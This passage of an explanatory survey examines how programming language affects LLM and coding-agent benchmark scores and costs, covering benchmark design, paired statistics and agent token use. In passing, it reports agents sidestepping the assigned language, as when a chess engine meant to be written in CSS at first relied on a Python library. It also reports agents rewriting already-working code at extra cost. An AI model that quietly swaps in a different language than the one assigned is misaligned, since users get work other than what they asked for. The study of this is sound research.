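| 84 | 1 | 84 | 84 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 60 | 6.5 |

Doubling the number of repositories reduces the standard error about twice as much as doubling the number of tasks from each. Six repositories can never provide more information than 6/ρ, or 60, independent tasks, however many tasks they supply. A benchmark would need the equivalent of about 390 independent tasks per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points between two languages. That takes at least 40 repositories per language even with many tasks from each, and about 90 with seven tasks from each.

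Adding a repository takes more work than adding a task, but automated setup has narrowed the difference. SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang averages 2.5 tasks per repository, which gives a design effect of only about 1.15 at ρ = 0.1.

Spreading tasks across projects isn't enough if a language has very few tasks. In *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), agents build 17 programs from scratch, each based on a different open-source project. Nine are in Python, two each in TypeScript, Go and C, and one each in C++ and Zig. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved everything except one TypeScript task and one C task, so it scored 100% in Python and 50% in TypeScript. But the 95% confidence interval for one success in two attempts runs from about 9% to 91%, and the failed TypeScript program passed 505 of its 507 hidden tests. Yang and colleagues decline to rank the languages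 on this evidence.

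## The same problem in several languages: single-attempt tests

When a benchmark poses the same problems in several languages and the versions are equivalent, differences in the task mix can't explain a score gap between languages. Most such benchmarks use short problems that a model solves by writing one function or program in a single attempt. These are easy to pose in many languages because the tests only need to check what the code returns or prints.

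### Translating the tests

The first large parallel benchmarks appeared in 2022. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues (2022) started with Python collections such as MBPP, a set of basic exercises. Each exercise has a description, the function's name and arguments, and a few tests. Their software converts these parts into a dozen other languages to create a benchmark called MBXP. It doesn't have to translate the solutions, because the model being tested has to write them.

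One Python test is `assert binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10`. The Java version takes several lines to call the function, compare the result with 10 and raise an exception if they differ. Java also needs a type for each argument, which the software infers from the values in the tests. If an argument is a whole number in one test and a decimal in another, the software uses the more general type.

*MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) did the same for 18 languages, with a small translator for each. Some details of Python have no exact counterpart elsewhere. Python's `==` compares two lists item by item, but a JavaScript test has to import a function to do that. An optional number is written `5` in Python but `Some(5)` in Rust. Up to five of the 164 problems in HumanEval, another Python collection, use types that languages such as C++ and Rust can't express, so the versions in those languages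 leave them out. *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023) adds that simple translation mishandles special characters and comparisons of decimal numbers.

Small choices in the translation can change a score as much as the language does. OpenAI's Codex, a model from that period, solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python and scored 2.3 points higher in JavaScript, a difference that could be due to chance. But its Perl score fell by 8 points when the prompt no longer named the function's arguments. Switching to multi-line comments raised its Racket score by 1.9 points and lowered its PHP score by 3.1.

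The results also depended on the problem set. The model InCoder did significantly better in Python than in any other language on HumanEval, but on MBPP it did better in TypeScript, JavaScript and PHP than in Python. A language effect measured on one set of problems may therefore be reversed on another.

### Checking only input and output

If the model writes a complete program that reads text and prints an answer, the same text files can test every language, so no translation is needed. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to extend LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark of recent contest problems, to twelve languages.

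Problems from the contest sites AtCoder and Codeforces already work this way. Problems from LeetCode, a site for interview practice, ask for a function instead, so the researchers converted each test to plain text once. In one problem, the function receives the list `[3, 2, 2]` and the number `2`. In the converted version, the program reads "3 2 2" on one line and "2" on the next, and must print "3". The problem description stays the same in every language.

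The conversion seems to have preserved the difficulty of the Python problems. The researchers' Python scores differed from the official LiveCodeBench scores by about three points on average and 8.6 at most. The other eleven languages had no official scores for comparison. The researchers also inspected about 500 problems by hand and found none whose meaning depended on the language.

### Three models, three language effects

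Ivanova and colleagues tested 24 open models, counting two settings of reasoning effort as separate models. The problems came out between February and May 2025, and there were about 131 of them, judging by the published percentages. Each score is the share of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over ten runs. The table shows five of the models and seven of the languages.

| Model (problems solved, %) | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | C# | Scala |
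|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 66.5 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 27.0 | 21.8 |

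GPT-OSS-120B scored less than a point lower in Rust than in Python, Qwen3-235B-Thinking 26 points lower and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B almost 62 points lower. All three models faced the same Rust problems, tests, compiler and limits, so those conditions alone can't explain why the last two dropped so much more than the first. Language therefore affects scores even when the problems are the same, but the effect varies greatly between models and can be close to zero.

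The evidence that language has a large effect on Qwen's score is stronger than the evidence that it has no effect on GPT-OSS-120B's. Even ignoring the pairing of problems, Qwen's loss in Rust is about 4.5 times its standard error, and the loss was 27 points on the full collection of 1,055 problems. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same rough calculation is consistent with a true difference of up to 11 points in either direction. However, GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.0% in both languages at low reasoning effort, which also suggests a small effect.

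The language effect can be near zero in some languages and large in others. GPT-OSS-120B scored within about a point of its Python score in eight languages, but 14 points lower in C# and 17 points lower in Scala. *Multi-Agent Strategies for Bridging Programming Language Gaps in Code Generation* (2025) likewise finds, on MBPP in 17 languages, that the ranking of languages by score varies from model to model.

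Repeated attempts distinguish a model that is unreliable in a language from one that can hardly use it. Qwen solved 82.4% of the Rust problems at least once in ten attempts, close to its 87.0% in Python. Nemotron solved only 18.3% in Rust, compared with 84.0% in Python. The gap between languages can also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased Qwen's single-attempt score in Rust from 47.7% to 54.2% but left its Python score almost unchanged.

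Ivanova and colleagues attribute Python's general advantage to training data and note that Nemotron had no explicit training in multiple programming languages. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training data.

Current models show much smaller gaps on problems of this kind. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 99 LeetCode problems in seven languages. In 89.7% of cases, a model solved a problem in all seven languages or in none. The failure rate ranged from 2.6% in TypeScript to 4.2% in C++, a gap of 1.6 points, although models failed about 1.6 times as often in C++. Twelve of the 13 models solved over 90% of the problems, which left little room for a larger gap. The seven languages also don't include Rust, Go or Scala.

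### Counting the problems that flip

Parallel tasks allow a more precise comparison than two separate scores. In this invented example, a model attempts 100 problems once in each language and solves 70 in Python and 60 in Rust:

| | Solved in Rust | Not solved in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in Python | 56 | 14 |
| Not solved in Python | 4 | 26 |

The 82 problems with the same result in both languages don't show which language is harder for the model. McNemar's test uses only the other 18, called discordant problems. If the language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favor Python or Rust. With *b* problems solved only in Python and *c* solved only in Rust, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual statistic as

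χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|14 − 4| − 1)² / 18 = 4.5,

which corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.03. When there are few discordant problems, an exact version is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes it as asking how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. Here that also gives 0.03.

If the 70% and 60% had come from two unrelated sets of 100 problems, the *p*-value would have been 0.14. Pairing helps because it removes the variation in difficulty between problems. The standard error of the ten-point gap is

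√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √17 / 100, or 4.1 points,

compared with 6.7 points for unrelated problems.

This test cannot be run from the two totals alone. If the model had solved 25 problems only in Python and 15 only in Rust, its scores would still be 70% and 60%, but the *p*-value would be 0.15. Benchmark reports should therefore include the result for each problem as well as the averages.

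McNemar's test needs one result per problem in each language. *Multi-LCB* runs each problem ten times, and treating its 131 problems as 1,310 independent pairs would be wrong. It is better to calculate the model's success rate on each problem in both languages, take the difference, and average the differences. The standard error can be calculated from their spread.

Comparing twelve languages in pairs takes 66 tests, which again requires a correction for multiple comparisons. *IRTIQA* (2026), which asks the same questions in English, Urdu and a mixture of the two, combines McNemar's test with Holm's correction. Another option is to fit a single statistical model to all the results. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats each question as a random effect to compare several language models at once. The same method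 could compare programming languages.

None of this works when the problems differ between languages. *McEval* (2024) covers many languages, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that its tasks aren't the same in each. *Green AI* (2026) reports a highly significant effect of language on McEval scores, with models scoring about five or six points lower in Rust than in Python and Java. That study pairs results by model, so differences between models can't explain the gap, but the Rust tasks may be harder.

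### What still differs between the versions

A model may face different conditions in different languages even when the problem text is identical. Some of these differences are mediators, so they belong in the total effect.

- **Time limits.** *Multi-LCB* allows six seconds per test in every language, which leaves room for a much less efficient algorithm in C++ than in Python. On one demanding benchmark, Rua and colleagues found that the median Python program took about 51 times as long as the median C++ program. Java, Kotlin and Scala programs also have to start a virtual machine, although this normally uses only a small part of six seconds.
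- **Number types and libraries.** One AtCoder problem has inputs of up to 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Python's integers can be any size, but a C++ program that uses the ordinary `int` type will usually get the wrong answer. Python's standard library also includes tools, such as a function that lists all permutations, that a Rust programmer would have to write or get from an outside package.
- **Reading the input.** Turning "3 2 2" into a list takes one short line in Python and several steps in Java or Rust. A model can therefore fail in Java even if it knows how to solve the problem.
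- **The choice of problems.** A set with many text-processing problems may suit Python, while one with heavy calculations under a time limit may suit C++.

Other differences come from the benchmark and would bias even the total effect. The main text and appendix of *Multi-LCB* list different compiler versions. According to the appendix, Scala programs ran on version 2.11.8, from 2016, which rejects some newer Scala code. This could explain part of GPT-OSS-120B's loss in Scala, though not why DeepSeek-R1 lost only four points there.

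The prompt may also have favored Python. The published example includes the phrase "when the python program runs", and according to the appendix, only the header of the code block changes for other languages. If so, a request for a Rust program also mentioned a Python program, although a separate system message named the correct language. This might especially confuse a model trained mostly on Python. *TREAT* (2025) describes a related problem, in which some Java tests failed automatically because of confusion between languages with similar names.

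In *Multi-LCB*, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript and 6.3% in JavaScript. Knowledge of the languages is hard to accept as the explanation, because TypeScript is closely based on JavaScript. The benchmark used different runtimes for the two languages, Deno and Node.js, so the model may have had trouble reading input in one of them.

Memorized solutions could also raise scores more in some languages than in others. Ivanova and colleagues used recent problems to reduce this risk. All of the problems appeared before August 5, 2025, which they list as the approximate training cutoff for GPT-OSS. But OpenAI released the models that day, so the true cutoff must be earlier.

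### Wrong answers, compile errors and timeouts

The appendix of *Multi-LCB* shows that wrong answers are the most common failure for every model, in Python and in the other languages. Compile errors are much more common in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python. Crashes are more common in Java, C# and Go, which fits the idea that reading the input causes trouble.

The most common type of failure isn't necessarily the cause of the gap between languages. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems in Python and 50 in Rust. It gives 25 wrong answers in Python and 27 in Rust, and another 18 of its Rust programs don't compile. Wrong answers are the largest category of failure in both languages, but compile errors account for most of the 20-point gap. Ivanova and colleagues similarly attribute some models' poor results in Rust and C++ mainly to syntax and type errors. Correcting those errors would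 recover only some of the lost points.

Timeouts are more frequent in Java, Rust and Go, and in models that reason at length. The appendix calls these three languages slower, but Rust and Go programs normally run much faster than Python programs. The timeouts more likely happened because the models wrote programs that were inefficient or got stuck in a loop.

The mix of failures also depends on the models. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) tested nine older open models on LeetCode problems in 12 languages, and compile errors made up 63% of the failures. The best model averaged only about 24% correctness. Results also aren't fully comparable across languages, because most languages had about 2,600 problems but Python had only 1,728.

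### One file and one attempt

A contest solution is a single file that the model writes from scratch. The model has no repository to read, no existing build to keep working and no outside dependencies to install, so the scores leave out any difficulties that these cause. Unlike a coding agent, the model also can't compile its program and correct it.

Results on longer programs may depend more on the language. Rua and colleagues also gave their 13 models ten complete programs to write, from a collection that programmers use to compare the speed of languages. A model had the same result on a program in all seven languages in 59.2% of cases, compared with 89.7% for the LeetCode problems. These programs were also harder for most models, which leaves more room for results to differ. GPT-6 Astra wrote all ten correctly in every language.

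## The same problem in several languages: agents

An agent that can compile and test its code often recovers from a mistake that would have made a single attempt fail. Recovering takes extra work, so a harder language may increase the work an agent does without lowering its score.

### One hundred problems in four languages

Wu and colleagues asked five models to solve the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, a functional language with little public code. They ran each combination of model, problem and language once, for a total of 2,000 runs. The problems are a random sample of the 499 in LiveCodeBench whose solutions read text and print an answer, the format *Multi-LCB* also uses.

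Every run used mini-swe-agent in a container with the compilers and build files already in place. The agent could see all the tests and run them with one command, and it was told to submit as soon as they passed. It had up to 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. Differences in task mix, hidden tests and project setup therefore can't explain the results.

The table shows how often at least one version of the agent's program passed all the tests. This can be slightly higher than the share of correct submissions, because agents sometimes break a working program.

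| Model (problems solved at some point, %) | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84 | 82 | 86 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 84 | 79 | 84 | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

Only Gemma's OCaml result stands out. Apart from that, no model's rate varies by more than seven points, and Sonnet did worst in Python.

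### Comparing costs on the same problem

The number of output tokens, which includes the model's reasoning, varied much more. Wu and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to each language model's results:

log(*T<sub>iL</sub>*) = α + λ<sub>L</sub> + *u<sub>i</sub>* + ε<sub>iL</sub>

*T<sub>iL</sub>* is the number of tokens the agent used on problem *i* in language *L*. The language effect λ<sub>L</sub> is zero for Python, so α is the average for Python. Each problem has its own shift, *u<sub>i</sub>*, which is the same in all four languages and comes from a normal distribution. The last term, ε<sub>iL</sub>, is whatever remains, including luck. Because the model uses logarithms, e<sup>λ</sup> is a ratio. A λ of 0.25 means that the agent uses about 1.28 times as many tokens in that language as in Python on the same problem.

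| Model (cost relative to Python) | Java | Rust | OCaml | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 0.97 |

All of these differences from Python are statistically significant except Gemma's in Java and Rust. Using OCaml cost 1.28 to 1.69 times as much as using Python, depending on the model. Rust cost slightly more than OCaml for GLM and GPT-5.5.

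Excluding language effects, 73% to 97% of the variance lies between problems, as measured by the intraclass correlations. This is because most of the work is finding a method, and a problem that needs a long search needs it in every language. Sonnet's median Python run used 1,348 tokens, but its average was 5,630, so a few problems must have used many times more tokens than the typical one. A language that adds 28% makes little difference to that spread.

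Because the correlation is high, the parallel design also makes the estimates much more precise. If each language had its own 100 problems, Sonnet's standard error for λ would be 1 / √(1 − 0.97), or 5.8, times as large. The 95% confidence interval for OCaml's cost ratio would widen from 1.18–1.39 to roughly 0.8–2.1, and the effect would be undetectable.

The ratios describe a typical problem rather than total token use. Dividing all the tokens Sonnet used by the number of problems it solved gives 6,099 per solved problem in Python and 4,534 in Rust, which reverses the order the ratios gave. A few very long runs can determine such a total, and with only one run per problem the reversal could be luck. But a company setting a budget pays for the long runs too, so it needs the total as well as the ratio.

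### What the agents spent the tokens on

Longer programs explain little of why the three open models (Gemma, Qwen and GLM) used more tokens in OCaml than in Python. Their median program had 272 tokens in OCaml and 190 in Python, while their median run used 6,706 tokens in OCaml and 2,548 in Python. Code length may matter more for GPT-5.5, which usually wrote a solution once, tested it and submitted it. Its median run used 247 more tokens in Java than in Python. If its programs are about as long as those of the open models, the longer Java file accounts for roughly a third of that difference.

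Wu and colleagues saved every version of each program, ran the tests on it, and had a language model label the work between versions. Of Gemma's failed OCaml versions, 92% had compile-time errors and 8% gave wrong answers. On one problem, Gemma rewrote the program 14 times without progress, for a while alternating between exact copies of two earlier versions. Then it identified the OCaml error, and the same algorithm passed every test.

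Gemma used about 41% of its OCaml tokens to fix, debug and undo its own work, compared with about 13% of its Python tokens. Sonnet used about 6% of its tokens this way in OCaml and 9% in Python, so its 28% penalty must have another source.

Agents also kept rewriting programs that already worked. In Python, Gemma used a median of 1,820 tokens to reach a correct solution and another 3,628 afterward, often on comments or unnecessary optimization. It did this on 34% of the Python problems and 12% of the OCaml problems. This extra rewriting inflates the Python token counts that the other languages are compared with, so Gemma's OCaml penalty would probably be larger without it.

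Many agents worked out a solution in Python first. GPT-5.5 ran Python code on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust problems and 18% of the Java problems. On one problem, Sonnet spent 23 turns exploring in Python and then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests the first time.

Wu and colleagues expected the models to have been trained on less Rust and OCaml, because a large public collection of code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java but only 12 of Rust. The amount of training data can't fully explain the differences in cost, though, because four of the five models cost between 18% and 34% more to run when working in Java than in Python.

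### Why the success rate hides the difference

Repeated attempts can turn a large difference in skill into a small difference in success. In this invented example, an agent gets up to five independent attempts at each problem and stops when one passes:

| | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single attempt passes | 90% | 60% |
| Problems solved within five attempts | Over 99.9% | 99.0% |
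| Average number of attempts | 1.11 | 1.65 |

The agent scores 30 points lower in Rust on a single attempt but only one point lower after five, though the cost is about 1.5 times as high in Rust.

Under a tight budget, an agent that needs more tokens in one language also fails more often in that language. Gemma ran out of time or turns on 51 of the 100 OCaml problems and 18 of the Python problems. The token ratio of 1.44 counts only the tokens Gemma used before the cutoff, so it is probably too low. Studies should therefore report success and token use together, along with the limits on each run.

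The 2,000 runs cover only short problems with visible tests and use a single scaffold, so the cost ratios may not hold for large repositories.

### Programs that write the program

Agents sometimes avoid an unfamiliar language almost entirely. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* tested six agents on the same 80 simple problems in four esoteric languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes. Models score close to 100% on these problems in Python or JavaScript. Agents could run their code locally and had three chances to pass the hidden tests.

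| Agent (problems solved, %) | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 score within half a point of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 65 points apart in Brainfuck. A score on Python issues can therefore be a very poor guide to how well an agent performs in an unfamiliar language.

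Brainfuck has eight commands. Four move along a row of memory cells or change the current cell by one, and the other four handle loops, input and output. Writing it by hand means keeping track of what every cell holds. The two strongest agents instead wrote Python programs that kept track of the cells and printed the Brainfuck code. On one problem, Opus first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every hidden test.

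Banning generators reduced the number of Brainfuck problems solved from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The generators didn't have to be in Python. Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

Knowing about the strategy wasn't enough for weaker agents. Sonnet still solved 12 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to use a generator, but it solved 64 when given a library of helper code for building generators. Haiku solved seven even with the library.

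These successes require knowledge of Brainfuck, because an agent can't write or debug a generator without understanding what each command does. But they don't show that the agent can read or edit Brainfuck that someone else wrote. The score with generators banned more closely measures how well an agent writes the language directly, though it also reflects how well the agent keeps track of a long, repetitive program.

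An agent that solves a problem in Python and then writes the answer in OCaml shows more competence in OCaml than one that uses a generator, since it still has to write the OCaml itself. A generator is rarely an option for a company with an existing Rust project. The agent has to edit files that people maintain, and those people would be unlikely to accept thousands of lines of generated code.

### Correct programs that run slowly

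Programs that pass the same tests can also differ in quality. Cheng, Ringoot and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance*, gave three agents ordinary versions of 12 textbook algorithms in Python, Julia and C++, and asked for parallel versions that use several processor threads. For the five sorting algorithms, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced correct programs in all three languages after one prompt. Cursor's Composer 2.0 needed one prompt in C++, three in Python and five in Julia, where it kept making type errors.

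None of GPT-5.4's parallel sorting programs ran faster than the originals at the size where the researchers compared them. Sonnet did better, and other results depended on the kind of algorithm:

| Parallel programs faster than the original | Python | Julia | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Graph algorithms | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Search algorithms | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

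C++ comes first for graphs and last for searching, so these results don't give an overall ranking of the languages. Some of the gains are only 1% to 3%, which could be noise in an average of three timed runs. The parallel tools also differed between languages, with separate processes in Python and threads in C++. And the prompt forbade the agents to skip parallelism for small inputs, even though a good programmer would often do so.

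A speedup compares a program only with the original in the same language. The best Python program from the search achieved a 1.7-fold speedup, from 54 to 32 milliseconds. The same algorithm in C++ took 6.6 milliseconds, which was slower than the C++ original's 4.9 but still almost five times as fast as the Python version.

### Whole programs from one specification

To test larger programs, researchers can have agents build the same program from scratch in several languages. Endoh did this with a simplified version of Git, and the average cost ranged from $0.36 in Ruby to $0.74 in C and Haskell, excluding versions with added type checkers. Much of the difference may come from starting a project. OCaml took 2.5 times as long as Python for the first version, but only 1.1 times as long when the agent added features. Haskell took more than twice as long as Python in both stages.

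In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used a specification from a 1986 experiment with human programmers. The specification describes a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on 15 geometric conditions. They had 23 combinations of model and scaffold write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. It passed all 200 screening tests for 18 of the 23 combinations in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal.

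The five-case gap between Python and Pascal is weak evidence of a language effect. Even if every combination that succeeded in Pascal also succeeded in Python, an exact McNemar test would give a *p*-value of 0.06, and any other pattern would give a higher one.

Most of the remaining errors had little to do with the language. On a million further inputs, 21 of the 48 accepted programs failed at least once, and the failures clustered in the same two conditions in all three languages. The agents had computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

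Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, tried a larger program and many more languages. They had Claude Code and Codex build 34 chess engines, 29 of them from scratch in 17 languages, and got a working engine in every language. Only engines in mainstream compiled languages reached the highest playing strength, partly because faster programs can search more moves. Playing strength therefore doesn't measure how well the agents knew the languages.

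Costs varied enormously between engines in the same language. The table gives the cheapest and most expensive from-scratch engines with recorded costs in four languages, at the same price per token:

| Language | Cheapest | Most expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Java | $1.96 | $30.53 |
| Rust | $21.36 | $103.19 |
| LaTeX | $7.74 | $170.26 |
| COBOL | $181.62 | $473.50 |

One LaTeX engine cost less than either Rust engine, although LaTeX is a typesetting system. With so few engines per language and up to 22-fold differences within a language, only very large language effects would be visible. The sessions also had no fixed budget or stopping point. Acher and Jézéquel list six confounders, including the budget and chance differences between sessions, and don't claim that the language caused the differences in cost or strength.

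The engines also differ in design. One C engine stores the board as patterns of bits and the other as an eight-by-eight grid. A shared specification fixes what the program should do, but each agent may still solve a different engineering problem. Agents can also avoid the assigned language. One engine that was supposed to use CSS, a language for styling web pages, at first relied on a Python chess library.

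ProgramBench holds the required behavior constant more strictly. The agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The hidden tests work for any language because they run the new program and compare its output and files with the original's (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*). In *ProgramGym*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built 1,648 training tasks of this kind from projects in C, C++, Go and Rust.

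Agents can currently choose any compiled language for these tasks. If researchers instead had agents write each program in several assigned languages, they would have a large parallel benchmark. They would still need to check whether using the original program's language gives agents an advantage. For example, a Go program's error messages may be easier to reproduce exactly with Go's own libraries.

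### The same bug in two languages

Evidence on fixing the same bug in several languages comes almost entirely from small programs. QuixBugs, one of the test sets in *MultiMend* (2025), contains 40 short faulty programs, each in both Java and Python. *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) describes a system that translates a faulty program into a language the model repairs better. On 5,068 bugs in 11 languages, the largest reported gain was in Rust, where the success rate within ten attempts rose by 22%. This suggests that a bug's language affects repair, but the system also refined its fixes over several rounds, and translation can remove a bug by accident.

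No published benchmark appears to present a real repository and its bug in two languages. The main obstacle is that the two versions may not be equally hard. A line-by-line port from Python to Rust would make an agent's knowledge of normal Rust projects less useful. An idiomatic port would have a different structure, so the fix might touch different files.

Some bugs can't be carried over to another language in an idiomatic port. In Python, a list used as a default argument keeps its contents from one call to the next, which is a common source of errors. Rust has no default arguments, so a Rust version of a task built on this bug would need a different one.

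Tests are also difficult to carry over. Python tests often replace an internal function with a fake one while the program is running. Rust code usually has to be designed to allow this, so the port would need a different structure or different tests.

*From Translation to Superset* (2026) shows how a port can drift from the original even when its developers check it carefully. The developers ported a coding agent from Rust to Python, which made the code 15.9 times shorter. The two versions scored about the same on two benchmarks, but those runs exposed several bugs that every unit test had missed. The developers also added error recovery features that the Rust version lacked, so the programs no longer did the same thing.

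Even with a perfect port, the comparison might favor the original language. A model may have memorized the original project and its fix during training, but it can't have memorized a port that researchers have just written. One safeguard is to write a fresh version in the original language too, with new names and structure, and compare the agent's results on the two new versions.
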